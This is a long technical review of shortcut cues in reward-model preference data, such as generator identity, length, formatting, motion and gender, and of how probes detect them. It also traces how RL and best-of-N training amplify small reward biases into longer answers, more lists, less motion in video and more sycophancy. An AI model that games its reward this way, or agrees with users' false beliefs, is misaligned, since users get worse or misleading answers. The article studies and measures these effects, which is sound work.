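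Even if Li and colleagues are right about the training data, four generators are too few to be conclusive. They note that the pattern would arise by chance one time in eight. Four differences can be positive or negative in 16 ways, and in two of these the known generators all have one sign and the unknown ones all have the other. The differences are also not independent, since every win for one generator is a loss for another.

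VideoReward also ranks the four generators in the same order as people do, although HunyuanVideo and CogVideo are nearly tied. A model that recognised each generator and applied this ranking to every pair should score far above both 50.6% and 56.3%. VideoReward clearly misjudges some generators on average, but this does not show that it identifies which generator made a clip and scores the clip accordingly.

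### Images from a single generator

If reward models depend on differences between generators, they should do worse when both outputs come from the same one. Xu and colleagues' image tests allow a rough check. Their 500 image pairs in MonetBench all come from one generator, SDXL, while HPDv2, a large public dataset, mixes images from several. HPSv2 scored 83.3% on HPDv2 and 55.6% on the SDXL pairs. PickScore fell from 79.8% to 57.6%, and VisionReward from 81.7% to 59.5%.

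We would expect such large drops if the models relied on generator identity, but there are other explanations. Two images from the same generator are likely to be closer in quality, which makes people's choices less predictable. VisionReward's weights also come partly from 24,000 HPDv2 pairs, so that test resembles its training data.

Sharpness counts towards quality in images, as it did in the guidelines for VideoReward's annotators. Ten of the 61 yes-or-no questions that Xu and colleagues use to judge an image concern how clear it is and how refined its details are. Sharpness becomes a shortcut when a reward model gives it more weight than people do, or uses it to predict other aspects of the image's quality.

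### Choices in newer datasets

Wang and colleagues keep each generator's default resolution so that their reward model learns to handle different frame sizes and shapes. They control most other conditions. Both clips in a pair start from the same image and caption and follow the same camera movements, and all clips run at 15 frames per second. For the test set, annotators don't know which system made which clip.

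They also balance how often the main generators are compared with each other, and avoid asking a system for camera movements it doesn't support, since it would lose those comparisons automatically. Balancing stops one pairing from dominating the data, but if one system wins most of its comparisons, its identity still predicts the label, and its default resolution may help identify it. Hiding the names from annotators keeps brand loyalty out of the labels, but the reward model can still learn to recognise a system by how its videos look.

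Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Lightning*, chose a uniform format instead and process all their training pairs as 5-second clips at 720p. They combine four kinds of pairs:

- 30,000 pairs in which both clips come from the same generator with different random seeds, judged by five professional annotators
- 17,390 pairs across different generators, taken from VisionReward's data
- 12,000 pairs of a real video and a generated one, with the real video always preferred
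- 5,000 pairs of a normal clip and one that the generator made in very few processing steps, with the normal clip always preferred

In the first group, the same generator made both clips in each pair, so its identity cannot explain the label. In the last two groups, the clips' origin completely determines the label, so a predictor given only the origin of each clip would be right on all 17,000 of those pairs, about a quarter of the dataset.

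Cheng and colleagues found that their reward model tended to use superficial artefacts to distinguish the clips in easy pairs, such as real against generated. It also became less sensitive to small differences between clips from the same generator. To address this, they capped how much the model can gain from widening the score gap on easy pairs.

In their tests on VideoGen-RewardBench, with ties counted, training on the full dataset with the cap gave 72.2% accuracy. Leaving out the real-against-generated pairs reduced accuracy to 65.1%, so those pairs are useful for training. Keeping them but removing the cap gave 62.2%, which is lower than leaving them out.

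## How can a dataset be tested for shortcuts?

The basic test is a content-blind probe, like the one Li and colleagues ran on video benchmarks. The probe can use generator names, lengths and other superficial facts. If it does about as well as a full model, a good score on the dataset does not show that a model has judged the content. A fuller audit also checks which facts the probe relies on and how well models do on conflict pairs.

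### Guessing the label from half of the input

The method comes from natural language inference, where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first makes the second true, makes it false or leaves it open. To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a first sentence and wrote a second one for each of the three labels. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a basic text classifier on the second sentences alone. Nobody can do the task properly without the first sentence, but the classifier got 67% right, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it got about 53%, compared with 35% for guessing.

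The workers' writing habits revealed the labels. To contradict a sentence, they often added a word like "nobody" or "never". To write something that might be true, they added a purpose, such as "to catch a stick". To write something certainly true, they made the original vaguer, for example by replacing "dogs" with "animals". Length also helped predict the label, because half of the sentences with 12 or more words belonged to the "might be true" group. Gururangan and colleagues call such patterns annotation artefacts. The patterns exist only across the dataset, so each example may be correct.

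Gururangan and colleagues then divided the test questions into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong. The best of three full models, which read both sentences, scored 93.4% on the first group and 72.7% on the second. They warn that deleting the questions the classifier gets right can create new artefacts. For example, if you remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word will appear mostly under the other two labels and become a clue for those.

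### The EmoPrefer audit

In July 2026, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, applied the same idea to preference data. Each pair in the EmoPrefer dataset consists of two AI-written descriptions of the emotions in a video clip, and annotators chose the more accurate one. The audit mainly uses the second release, which has 2,096 pairs, seven generators and one annotator per pair. Without the 471 ties, 1,625 pairs remain. The procedure is easy to repeat on other data:

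1. Split the pairs into five parts and test every predictor on each part in turn, as Li and colleagues did.
2. Record the superficial facts. Yang and colleagues used 18 numbers per pair: four for length (both character counts, their difference and the logarithm of their ratio) and 14 that mark which of the seven generators wrote each description.
3. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the label from these numbers. Fit it again with lengths only and with generators only.
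4. Train ordinary judges, which read both descriptions and pick one, on the same pairs. Show them each pair in both orders and average the results. A judge that Yang and colleagues trained on one order scored 79.7 or 30.9 depending on which description came first.
5. Compare all the predictors again on pairs of similar length and on conflict pairs.

For the length-matched test, they kept the 310 pairs whose descriptions differ in length by less than 15% of the longer one. To find the conflict pairs, they calculated each generator's win rate in the training parts and predicted that the description from the more successful generator would win. This rule agreed with the annotator on 1,073 pairs (66%), and the other 552 are the conflict pairs.

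The scores below are weighted F1, a measure similar to accuracy that averages performance over the two positions. Random guessing would score about 51 on the full set.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | Length-matched (310) | Conflict pairs (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator names only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Lengths and generator names | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
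| Text judge, 7 billion parameters | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Audio-visual judge, 7 billion parameters | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Same audio-visual model, not trained on EmoPrefer | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

A logistic regression that uses neither the wording of the descriptions nor any video frames scores within one point of a judge that is given the descriptions, 12 frames and the audio. Most of the regression's success comes from the generator names. The generators' win rates range from 32% to 79%, and every pair contains two different generators, so the names are always informative. The names also provide information beyond length, because the generator with the longest descriptions wins only 63% of the time.

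Only the probe is given the generators' names, which could make the comparison unfair, but any model that reads the descriptions can learn to identify their generators. Yang and colleagues trained another simple classifier to name the generator from the words and two-word phrases in a description, and it was right 99.5% of the time, against 14.3% by chance.

Watching the video made no detectable difference. Among the length-matched pairs, there were 38 where only the text judge was right and 37 where only the audio-visual judge was right. But with so few pairs, the test could have missed a real gain of about 5 points.

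On conflict pairs, the text judge chose the more successful generator 80% of the time and the audio-visual judge 73% of the time. The audio-visual judge's overall score implies that it chose the more successful generator nearly nine times in ten when the annotator did too. A model that followed generator identity alone would have chosen that generator equally often in both groups, so the audio-visual judge must have used some information about individual pairs, though not necessarily from the video.

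The smaller first release of EmoPrefer has even stronger confounds. It contains only pairs on which all three annotators agreed, but it has just two generators. Length alone and generator name alone each score 79.7, and only one of the 563 pairs without a tie is length-matched. Using more annotators made the labels more reliable but could not separate the effect of length from that of generator identity.

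### Checking what the probe relies on

A probe can also succeed for an unexpected reason, such as a mistake in how the data was split. Yang and colleagues therefore shuffled the generator names across pairs, keeping each pair's two names together, and retrained the generator-only probe. Its score fell from 65.5 to 47.3, about the same as always choosing the position that wins more often (46.9), so the shuffled names did not help it predict preferences.

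The probe trained on both generator identity and length was also tested by swapping one of them at a time. Swapping only the two generator names in each test pair changed its choice in 45% of pairs, and swapping only the lengths changed it in 32%. The probe therefore depends more on identity than on length, although this does not show what the annotators or the judges relied on.

### Is anything left without length and identity?

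Yang and colleagues next tried to train a model that could not use either cue. They adapted ODIN, a method for repairing length bias, as a diagnostic. Their reward model scores a description with three separate outputs, called heads, and adds them up:

score = content + length + generator

The model learns from the Bradley–Terry loss on the total score, plus a penalty:

penalty = |ρ(content head, length)| + |ρ(content head, win rate)| − ρ(length head, length) − ρ(generator head, win rate)

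Here ρ is a correlation, and the win rate belongs to the generator that wrote the description. The first two terms discourage the content head from correlating with either cue, and the last two encourage the other heads to capture the cues. A further term keeps the heads from relying on the same internal features. Only the content head is used at test time.

The text version's content head scored 50.5 on the full set, which is near chance, while the three-headed model without the correlation penalty scored 61.3. The audio-visual content head scored 46.2, compared with 58.2 for an ordinary single-headed version. The audio-visual content head reached 58.4 on the conflict pairs, but it chose the more successful generator in only 42% of them. The model had overcorrected and begun to favor the less successful generators.

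These results do not prove that the annotators ignored content. If some generators describe emotions better, their higher win rates reflect quality, and the penalty removes that quality along with the style. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. The content head could still have learned to distinguish a generator's good descriptions from its bad ones, but it had only about 1,300 training pairs.

Using one annotator per pair also makes the conflict pairs harder to interpret. Suppose the more successful generator's description is truly better in 80% of pairs, and annotators pick the wrong description 20% of the time. The labels would then favour that generator in 68% of pairs, close to the actual 66%. Half of the conflict pairs would be annotator mistakes, so even a perfect judge would agree with the label in only 50% of them. The trained judges did much worse than that, which still suggests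 that they favour certain generators.

### Probes on other preference datasets

Length alone can be tested in minutes. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, trained a length-only classifier on eight preference benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Accuracy from length alone |
|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 96% |
| LLMBar, adversarial pairs | 80% |
| RewardBench, easy pairs | 77% |
| MT-Bench | 62% |
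| Arena | 59% |
| JudgeBench | 52% |
| PKU-Safe | 51% |
| HH-RLHF | 49% |

A high figure can also mean that the better answers tend to be shorter. In LLMBar's adversarial pairs, the worse answer is deliberately made to look better, and always choosing the shorter answer is right 80% of the time. A judge with the usual bias toward longer answers would lose points on that benchmark, but a model trained on such pairs could learn to favor shorter answers regardless of quality.

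A figure near 50% does not show that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, demonstrated this by hiding the label in language-inference data as a two-part code, with one code word in each sentence. A classifier given only one sentence could do no better than chance, but one given both could recover every label from the code. The length test finds no useful cue in HH-RLHF, but the dataset could still contain others.

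Benchmark makers can run such probes before release. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) pairs an answer that meets a particular user's needs with one that doesn't. It trained one probe on the frequencies of 150 function words, such as "the" and "of", and another on five style measures, including length and punctuation. The probes reached 61% to 65% accuracy. It also used a language model to paraphrase every answer, which changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points.

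They conclude that reward models do not use stylistic shortcuts on this benchmark. The paraphrasing test supports this for wording, but it is weaker evidence about length or the number of sentences, which a paraphrase may preserve. The six reward models averaged only 60% to 68% on the original answers, so the probes did about as well as some of them, though the probes had the advantage of training on the benchmark's own labels.

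### Finding shortcuts that nobody suspected

A probe tests only the facts that a researcher thought to include. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated the search for others:

1. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests superficial patterns. It writes each one as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as "the answer has more than 300 words".
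2. A second language model checks the code, and the program removes near-duplicates.
3. The program runs every rule on the whole dataset and tests whether it goes with a particular label more often than chance would explain, with a correction for the number of rules tested.
4. It tests the surviving rules again on examples that it had set aside.

A later stage of UNMASK checks whether a trained model uses a pattern. A language model edits the pattern out of a text without changing the correct label, and the program measures how much the trained model's prediction changes. Ravuru and Srivastava left this stage out when they applied UNMASK to RewardBench 2, so the results below describe the benchmark and not any reward model.

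| Part of RewardBench 2 | Pattern | Points to | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | More than 300 words | Rejected answer | 6.4 |
| Focus | More than 3 bullet points | Rejected answer | 6.1 |
| Safety | Request about personal information, answered with a refusal | Preferred answer | 161 |
| Safety | Apologetic language | Preferred answer | 25.5 |
| Math | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Preferred answer | 22.7 |
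| Factuality | Section headings | Preferred answer | 2.8 |
| Ties | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected answer | 2.0 |

An odds ratio of 6.4 means that the odds of rejection are 6.4 times as high for answers over 300 words as for the rest. The patterns differ between parts of the benchmark. Headings are associated with good answers in Factuality, while long answers with many bullet points tend to be rejected in Focus. A single probe for the whole benchmark could miss these opposite effects. In Precise_IF, which tests instruction-following, none of the 95 candidate rules survived.

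Some of these patterns are probably not shortcuts. Refusing to reveal somebody's personal information is often the right answer, so a reward model that favours such refusals may be scoring them correctly. In the Ties part, naming a Harry Potter house also predicts the preferred answer, presumably because a question asked for one. UNMASK finds patterns that predict the label, but someone still has to decide whether each pattern is part of what makes an answer good.

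This search can also miss important cues. The rules that Ravuru and Srivastava list for RewardBench 2 describe one answer at a time, sometimes with its prompt, and none compares the lengths of two competing answers. That may be why they seem much weaker than the 96% that Mukherjee and Sitaram got from length alone. The search would also miss a visual or writing style that is hard to express in short code.

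### From the dataset to the model

A successful probe shows that a model could reach the probe's score without using the content, but not that a particular model did. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a trained language inference model ignores context. They took examples whose labels a simple model could guess from superficial clues, then rewrote the context to change the correct label without changing the sentence that contained the clues. On the 600 rewritten examples, a model trained on the original data, with the clues left in, was right about three-quarters of the time or more in most categories, but only 42% of the time in the worst. It had learned to use the context even though the clues would often have been enough.

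That finding does not hold everywhere. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and datasets and found that some models rely on partial inputs, depending on the task and the data. UNMASK's editing stage revealed differences between models trained on the same data. BERT, an older language model, used three negation patterns in MultiNLI that RoBERTa, a related model, did not. Neither model used the pattern with the highest odds ratio.

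To find out whether a model relies on a cue, researchers have to change the cue while keeping the correct answer the same. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) describes such a test for metadata, such as quality scores attached to the options in a multiple-choice question. The tester removes the score, puts it on the right option, moves it to a wrong one or puts it on all of them, and checks whether the model's choice follows the score.

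*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) shows how much a test's result can depend on whether the model was trained on the benchmark. In the benchmark studied, a judge reads the log of an AI agent's actions and must find the step where the benchmark's makers planted an error. In one set of 311 logs, the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after the error, so picking the last step with any reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. GPT-4.1, without training on the benchmark, found 58.8% of the errors, while small models trained on the benchmark's labels found nearly all of them.

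Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9, while the trained models lost between 31 and 99. The cue was in the data for every model, but only those trained on the dataset's labels had come to depend on it.

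## How does a reward model learn the shortcut, and what does training on its scores do?

A reward model learns a shortcut when a superficial cue helps predict the labels and the model detects quality only weakly. A policy trained on its scores can then produce far more of that cue than the preference data contained. The most complete evidence on length dates from 2023. Work from 2026 finds that reward models still respond to length, although some newer ones favour short answers.

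### A reward model with two cues

Suppose a reward model has a noisy estimate of which answer in a pair is better and can also tell which is longer. The quality estimate points to the preferred answer in 65% of pairs, and the preferred answer is longer in 70% of pairs. Suppose also that the two cues are independent given the label, so the quality estimate is right 65% of the time whether or not the preferred answer is longer.

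The best way to combine such cues is to add their log-odds. A cue that is right with probability p is worth ln(p / (1 − p)):

quality reading: ln(0.65 / 0.35) = 0.62

length: ln(0.70 / 0.30) = 0.85

Bradley–Terry training, as a form of logistic regression, would arrive at these same weights. When both cues favour the same answer, the score difference is 1.47 and the model gives that answer an 81% chance of being preferred. When they disagree, length wins by 0.23 and the longer answer gets 56%. In 1,000 pairs, this happens:

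| Quality reading | Length | Pairs | Model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 455 | Right |
| Right | Wrong | 195 | Wrong |
| Wrong | Right | 245 | Right |
| Wrong | Wrong | 105 | Wrong |

The model now picks the longer answer every time, so it is right on the 700 pairs whose better answer is longer and wrong on the 300 whose better answer is shorter. The quality reading alone would have scored 65% on those 300 pairs. Training has still succeeded by every ordinary measure, since overall accuracy is 70% and average loss is 0.57, compared with 65% and 0.65 for the quality reading alone.

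Real signals come in degrees, so a big difference in quality can outweigh length. If the quality reading has normally distributed noise and is still right 65% of the time, the best combination of that reading and length is right on 72% of all pairs, but on only 24% of those whose better answer is shorter. That is less extreme, but still much worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

Either of two changes would fix the example. If the quality reading were right 75% of the time, it would have a weight of 1.10 and decide every disagreement. If the better answer were longer in exactly half of the pairs, length would get no weight. In practice, balancing the data in this second way has worked only some of the time.

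### Three datasets from 2023

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained reward models on three datasets and used each reward model to train a policy by reinforcement learning. All the models were 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

- WebGPT has 19,600 pairs of long answers to questions, labeled by people.
- Stack has 100,000 pairs of answers from the technical forum Stack Exchange, labeled by upvotes.
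- RLCD has 40,000 pairs of conversational replies. A language model wrote one reply under a prompt for good answers and the other under a prompt for bad ones, and that determines the label.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer is preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between score and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
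| Policy's average answer before training | 100 tokens | 203 tokens | 59 tokens |
| Policy's average answer after training | 230 tokens | 257 tokens | 94 tokens |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

The correlations compare eight answers to the same prompt, so they don't arise because some questions need longer answers. For the last row, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, scores hardly rose within bands, so nearly all of the gain came from writing longer answers. The Stack policy was already close to its length limit, so it had less room to raise its score this way.

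WebGPT has the weakest length skew in its labels but the strongest correlation between length and reward score. Its labels favor the longer answer 55.7% of the time, which is only 0.23 in log-odds. However, the correlation also depends on what else affects the scores, and a reward model with 61.5% accuracy has probably learned little besides length, so even a weak length cue can dominate.

Singhal and colleagues tracked individual training pairs over five passes through the data to see how this came about. For each pair, they averaged the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score over all passes but the first. They then grouped the pairs by this average and checked how often the longer answer was preferred in each group.

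Most pairs stayed near zero, meaning the model never learned to tell the two answers apart. The preferred answer was usually the longer one in the groups that the model got right with high confidence, and the shorter one in the groups that it got confidently wrong. The relationship was close to linear, and cleanest on WebGPT.

The researchers conclude that a small set of easy pairs, in which the longer answer wins, may dominate what the model learns. The plots show that the model's confident predictions follow length, but they are weaker evidence about the cause, because a model that relied on length for any other reason would produce the same plots. Training only on the low-confidence pairs did not remove the reliance on length. On WebGPT, the correlation with length fell only from 0.72 to 0.67.

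### What balancing did

Singhal and colleagues also balanced the data by length. For each difference in token count, they dropped surplus pairs so that the longer answer was preferred as often as the shorter one.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, original data | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced data | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |
| Correlation with length, original data | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
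| Correlation with length, balanced data | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |

Balancing removed the WebGPT reward model's length bias, but also almost everything else it had learned. It worked on Stack, where the reward model's accuracy fell but the policy trained on its scores wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, which AI judges preferred to the ordinary policy's answers 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation with length barely changed. Perhaps the longer replies there have other features, such as more detail, that still predict the label after balancing and also correlate with length in new answers. The policy trained with the balanced RLCD model wrote slightly shorter replies than the ordinary policy and won only 44% of comparisons against it.

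Changing the reinforcement learning instead of the data helped less. The researchers tried a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, rescaled scores, a penalty on length, and leaving long answers out of training. Some of these runs failed to raise the reward model's score, and in the others the policy still wrote longer answers than before training.

Reinforcement learning does not lengthen answers by itself, however. The scores of a harmlessness reward model trained on Anthropic's data had a correlation of about −0.3 with length, and a policy trained on those scores did not write longer answers. Refusals are short and usually harmless, so the preferred answers in that data tended to be shorter.

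### A reward for length alone

The most striking experiment in *A Long Way to Go* replaces the reward model with a formula:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward was highest when the answer had the target length (156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD) and did not depend on the answer's quality. AI judges simulating human annotators then compared each trained policy's answers with those it gave before training.

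| Win rate against the starting policy | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the reward model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Trained on length alone, no penalty for drifting | 53% | 58% | 51% |
| No training, longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

Rewarding length alone reproduced almost the whole improvement. A preference for long answers among the judges can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, the policy trained on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of the time, while the longest of eight answers averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. Training on length must have changed something besides the length of the answers.

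The researchers suggest that the penalty for drifting from the starting policy is responsible. Repetitive padding is improbable under that policy and so incurs a large penalty, which means the policy does better by adding description. Consistent with this, the runs without the penalty produced much longer answers on WebGPT and RLCD, and those answers won less often.

No people judged these answers, so the result shows only that the automated judges detected little benefit from training on the reward models' scores beyond that of training on a length target. Human readers might have noticed a difference.

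### Why optimisation magnifies a slight skew

Training a policy with a penalty for drifting has a known ideal solution. The new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × exp(score / β)

where β is again the price of drifting. If answers with some feature, such as a bulleted list, score b points more than they otherwise would, training multiplies the odds of that feature by exp(b / β).

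Suppose a policy writes lists in 8% of its answers, lists carry a bonus of 0.24 points, and β is 0.1. The bonus is small, giving an answer with a list only a 56% chance of being preferred over an otherwise equal answer without one. But it multiplies the odds of a list by exp(2.4), or about 11, which raises the share of answers with lists from 8% to 49%. With β at 0.04, the value in the standard runs of Singhal and colleagues, the ideal policy would write lists 97% of the time. Real training doesn't reach this ideal, but it moves the policy in the same direction.

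In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with exp(score / β) among the original policy's answers. Best-of-N follows a similar rule, with a weight of N × (quantile)^(N−1), where the quantile is an answer's rank by score on a scale from 0 to 1. Best-of-N can therefore multiply the share of answers with a given feature by at most N, while reinforcement learning has no such limit.

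Under this rule, a policy that never writes lists cannot learn to write them, because the ideal solution only reweights answers that the policy already gives. Under strong optimisation, the highest scores matter most, so lists could become more common even if they score lower than prose on average, as long as a few answers with lists score extremely high.

Shapira and colleagues tested the rule on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. As N grew, best-of-N made the policy more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

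### How far the outputs can move

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) measured how far trained policies moved from the preference data. Its reward models were based on T5, an older Google language model.

| What the reward model was trained for | Feature of the output | In the data | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful chat answers | Written as a list | About 8% of preferred and of rejected answers | About 50% |
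| Good summaries of Reddit posts | Length | Preferred summaries slightly longer | Doubled |
| Good summaries of Reddit posts | Longest stretch shared with the post | Slight preference for copying | Doubled |
| Factually consistent news summaries | Length and use of numbers | No preference pairs | Both fell quickly |

The lists are the most surprising case, since the data showed no visible preference for them. The example above suggests how this can happen. If 8% of answers are lists and a list wins 56% of the time against prose, then 8.9% of preferred answers and 7.1% of rejected ones will be lists. Someone could easily read both figures as "about 8%", yet a bonus of that size is enough to raise a policy's share of lists to 50%. We don't know whether the reward models learned such a slight preference from the labels. They may instead have generalised badly to answers unlike those in the data.

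The news summaries show a shortcut in the other direction. A summary that contains less information and leaves out the numbers is less likely to contradict the article.

Eisenstein and colleagues averaged five reward models with different random starting points, hoping to avoid such problems. Averaging helped with errors peculiar to one model. In best-of-N on the Reddit summaries, answers chosen by a single large reward model beat the starting policy's answers 85.3% of the time, and answers chosen by the average of five beat them 90% of the time, as judged by a still larger reward model. But averaging did not prevent any of the changes in the table, because the reward models shared the errors that caused them. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the models in an ensemble share a bias, the policy converges to the one that suits their biased average.

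### Reward models of 2025 and 2026

Newer reward models also rely on length, but not always in the same direction. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one as often when the correct answer is verbose as when it is concise. Every model had a statistically significant length bias. An older model based on DeBERTa had the classic bias toward longer answers. It did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length, but usually chose the correct answer when it was verbose. Some newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against verbosity, overcorrected and preferred concise wrong answers to correct ones.

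Lamparth and colleagues measured five reward models, four of them recent, on answers to the chat prompts in AlpacaEval. The absolute correlation between score and length averaged 0.32. This isn't directly comparable with the much higher figures from 2023, because it pools answers to different prompts. They also found that a length penalty during training can shift a policy towards overconfidence.

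Shapira and colleagues confirmed the effect of optimisation on more recent public models, but for a different cue, sycophancy. The run with length as the only reward and the analysis of easy pairs both used 7-billion-parameter models from 2023. Those results may not fully apply to today's reward models, which measure quality more accurately. In the two-cue example, that improvement alone would weaken the shortcut.

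### Video generators that learn to move less

In video, the cue may be stillness. *McSc* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a strong negative correlation between a clip's motion and its visual quality score. A plausible reason is that a generator has fewer chances to blur a hand or distort a face in a nearly still clip. A generator trained to raise its overall score can therefore do so by reducing motion.

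They compared versions of the generator VideoCrafter2 on VBench, an automatic benchmark:

| Version | Amount of motion | Smoothness of motion | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42.5 | 97.7 | 80.4 |
| Tuned with VideoDPO | 32.6 | 92.2 | 81.9 |
| Tuned with *McSc*'s method | 43.3 | 97.9 | 84.0 |

VideoDPO uses an automatic score to rank its pairs. After tuning with it, the total score rose even though the amount of motion fell by almost a quarter. The remaining motion also became less smooth, which a drop in the amount of motion would not explain, so VideoDPO seems to have damaged motion in more than one way.

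The *McSc* method ranks clips with a new reward model, then gives a preferred clip more weight if it moves more than the rejected one and less weight if it moves less. Weighting by camera motion alone gave 38.7 for the amount of motion, weighting by object motion alone gave 40.6, and using both gave 43.3. The new reward model may explain part of the recovery, but the differences between these versions suggest that the weights matter too. All of these motion figures come from one generator released in early 2024.

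### Spikes in the score

A video reward model can be accurate and still be a poor guide for training. *SoliReward* (Lian, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) had annotators mark single clips as pass or fail, for example on whether bodies looked deformed, and paired passing clips with failing ones. The Bradley–Terry loss on such pairs pushes the score of every passing clip above that of every failing one, but it doesn't limit how much scores differ among passing clips. If some passing clips share a superficial feature, the reward model may score them far above others that are just as good, and training a generator to maximize the score will then push it toward clips with that feature.

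The training method gives outliers extra influence. The generator produces eight clips for a prompt, and each clip's influence is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the eight scores are evenly spaced, the best clip gets about 1.5. If seven are equal and one is higher, the higher one gets about 2.5. Because of the division, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number changes nothing, so the harm comes from outliers rather than from a wide spread of scores in itself.

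Lian and colleagues trained one reward model on the ordinary pairs and another on those pairs plus pairs of passing clips labeled as ties. They then used each model to train the generator HunyuanVideo.

| | Reward model's accuracy | Realism of people in the clips | Motion quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo before training | – | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| Trained with the ordinary reward model | 77.6% | 0.869 | 0.17 |
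| Trained with the reward model that saw ties | 78.3% | 0.900 | 0.33 |

A difference of 0.7 points in accuracy went with more than twice the gain in realism. The motion score comes from VideoReward, which has its own biases, but the realism score from VBench-2.0 shows the same pattern. Lian and colleagues attribute the gap to spikes on shortcut features. They show that the ordinary reward model produces more extreme values among the top clips, but they do not name a feature that the generator exploited, so shortcuts remain a plausible but unobserved explanation.

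### Following one bias from the labels to the clips

Few studies trace a single bias from labels to generated clips. *From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) does so for gender. Its prompts, such as "a person is baking cookies", often specify an ethnicity but never a gender, so a preference for showing a man or a woman has nothing to do with following the prompt.

The study began with pairs from two public image-preference datasets in which one image showed a man and the other a woman. Annotators favoured men for 18 of 26 activities in HPDv2 and women for 11 of 18 in Pick-a-Pic. Neither split is conclusive. If each activity were equally likely to favour men or women, a split at least as uneven as HPDv2's would occur about 8% of the time, and one at least as uneven as Pick-a-Pic's about half the time.

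Cai and colleagues scored images of men and women doing the same things with three reward models, all built on the image model CLIP. HPSv2.0 was trained on HPDv2 and PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, while the training data for HPSv2.1 is unpublished. They then tuned the same video generator with each reward model and had three vision-language models identify the gender of the person in each generated video. The score gap in the table is the average score for men minus the average for women, in standard deviations.

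| Reward model used for tuning | Score gap | Clips showing a man |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | +0.60 | 96% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% |
| Built to prefer men | +1.53 | 98% |
| Built to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% |

CLIP had a gap of −0.07, so the shift to +0.60 in HPSv2.0 came from training on preferences. In every row, the generator moved in the direction the reward model preferred, but the size of the gap poorly predicted the size of the change. HPSv2.1 barely favoured women, yet it changed the generator more than the model built to favour them did.

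The last two rows provide the strongest evidence that the labels cause the change. For these rows, Cai and colleagues made 2.94 million pairs of images with the same activity and ethnicity but different genders. They labeled the man as preferred in every pair for one reward model and the woman for the other. Both models also received the same ordinary preference pairs. Reversing the gender labels lowered the share of clips showing a man from 98% to 65%.

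Even the reward model built to prefer women left men in the majority, because the generator started at 90% men. The researchers chose not to train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the existing imbalance. Under the reweighting rule for policies, a reward model with no preference would leave the imbalance roughly unchanged, but they did not test this.

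## How accurate are reward models when style and quality disagree?

Many reward models choose wrongly more than half the time when the better answer is short and plain and the worse one is long and heavily formatted. When RM-Bench, a benchmark for such cases, appeared in October 2024, 13 of its top 20 reward models scored below 50% on them. Five models of up to 8 billion parameters did little better in a 2026 test, but a language model that reasons before judging has reached 80%. Some newer reward models also penalise long answers on one test and favour them on another.

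### What an average conceals

A reward model's overall accuracy combines two different figures:

accuracy = (share of agreeing pairs × accuracy on them) + (share of conflict pairs × accuracy on them)

Suppose the better answer is longer in 70% of pairs and shorter in the other 30%. A reward model that gets 90% of the first group and 40% of the second group right has an overall accuracy of 75%, the same as a model that gets 75% right in both groups. The two models score the same on an ordinary test, but a policy trained on the first model's scores is much more likely to learn to write long answers.

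Reporting accuracy separately on pairs where style and quality disagree would distinguish the two models. Natural datasets contain few such pairs, but benchmark designers can create them by rewriting the same answers in several styles.

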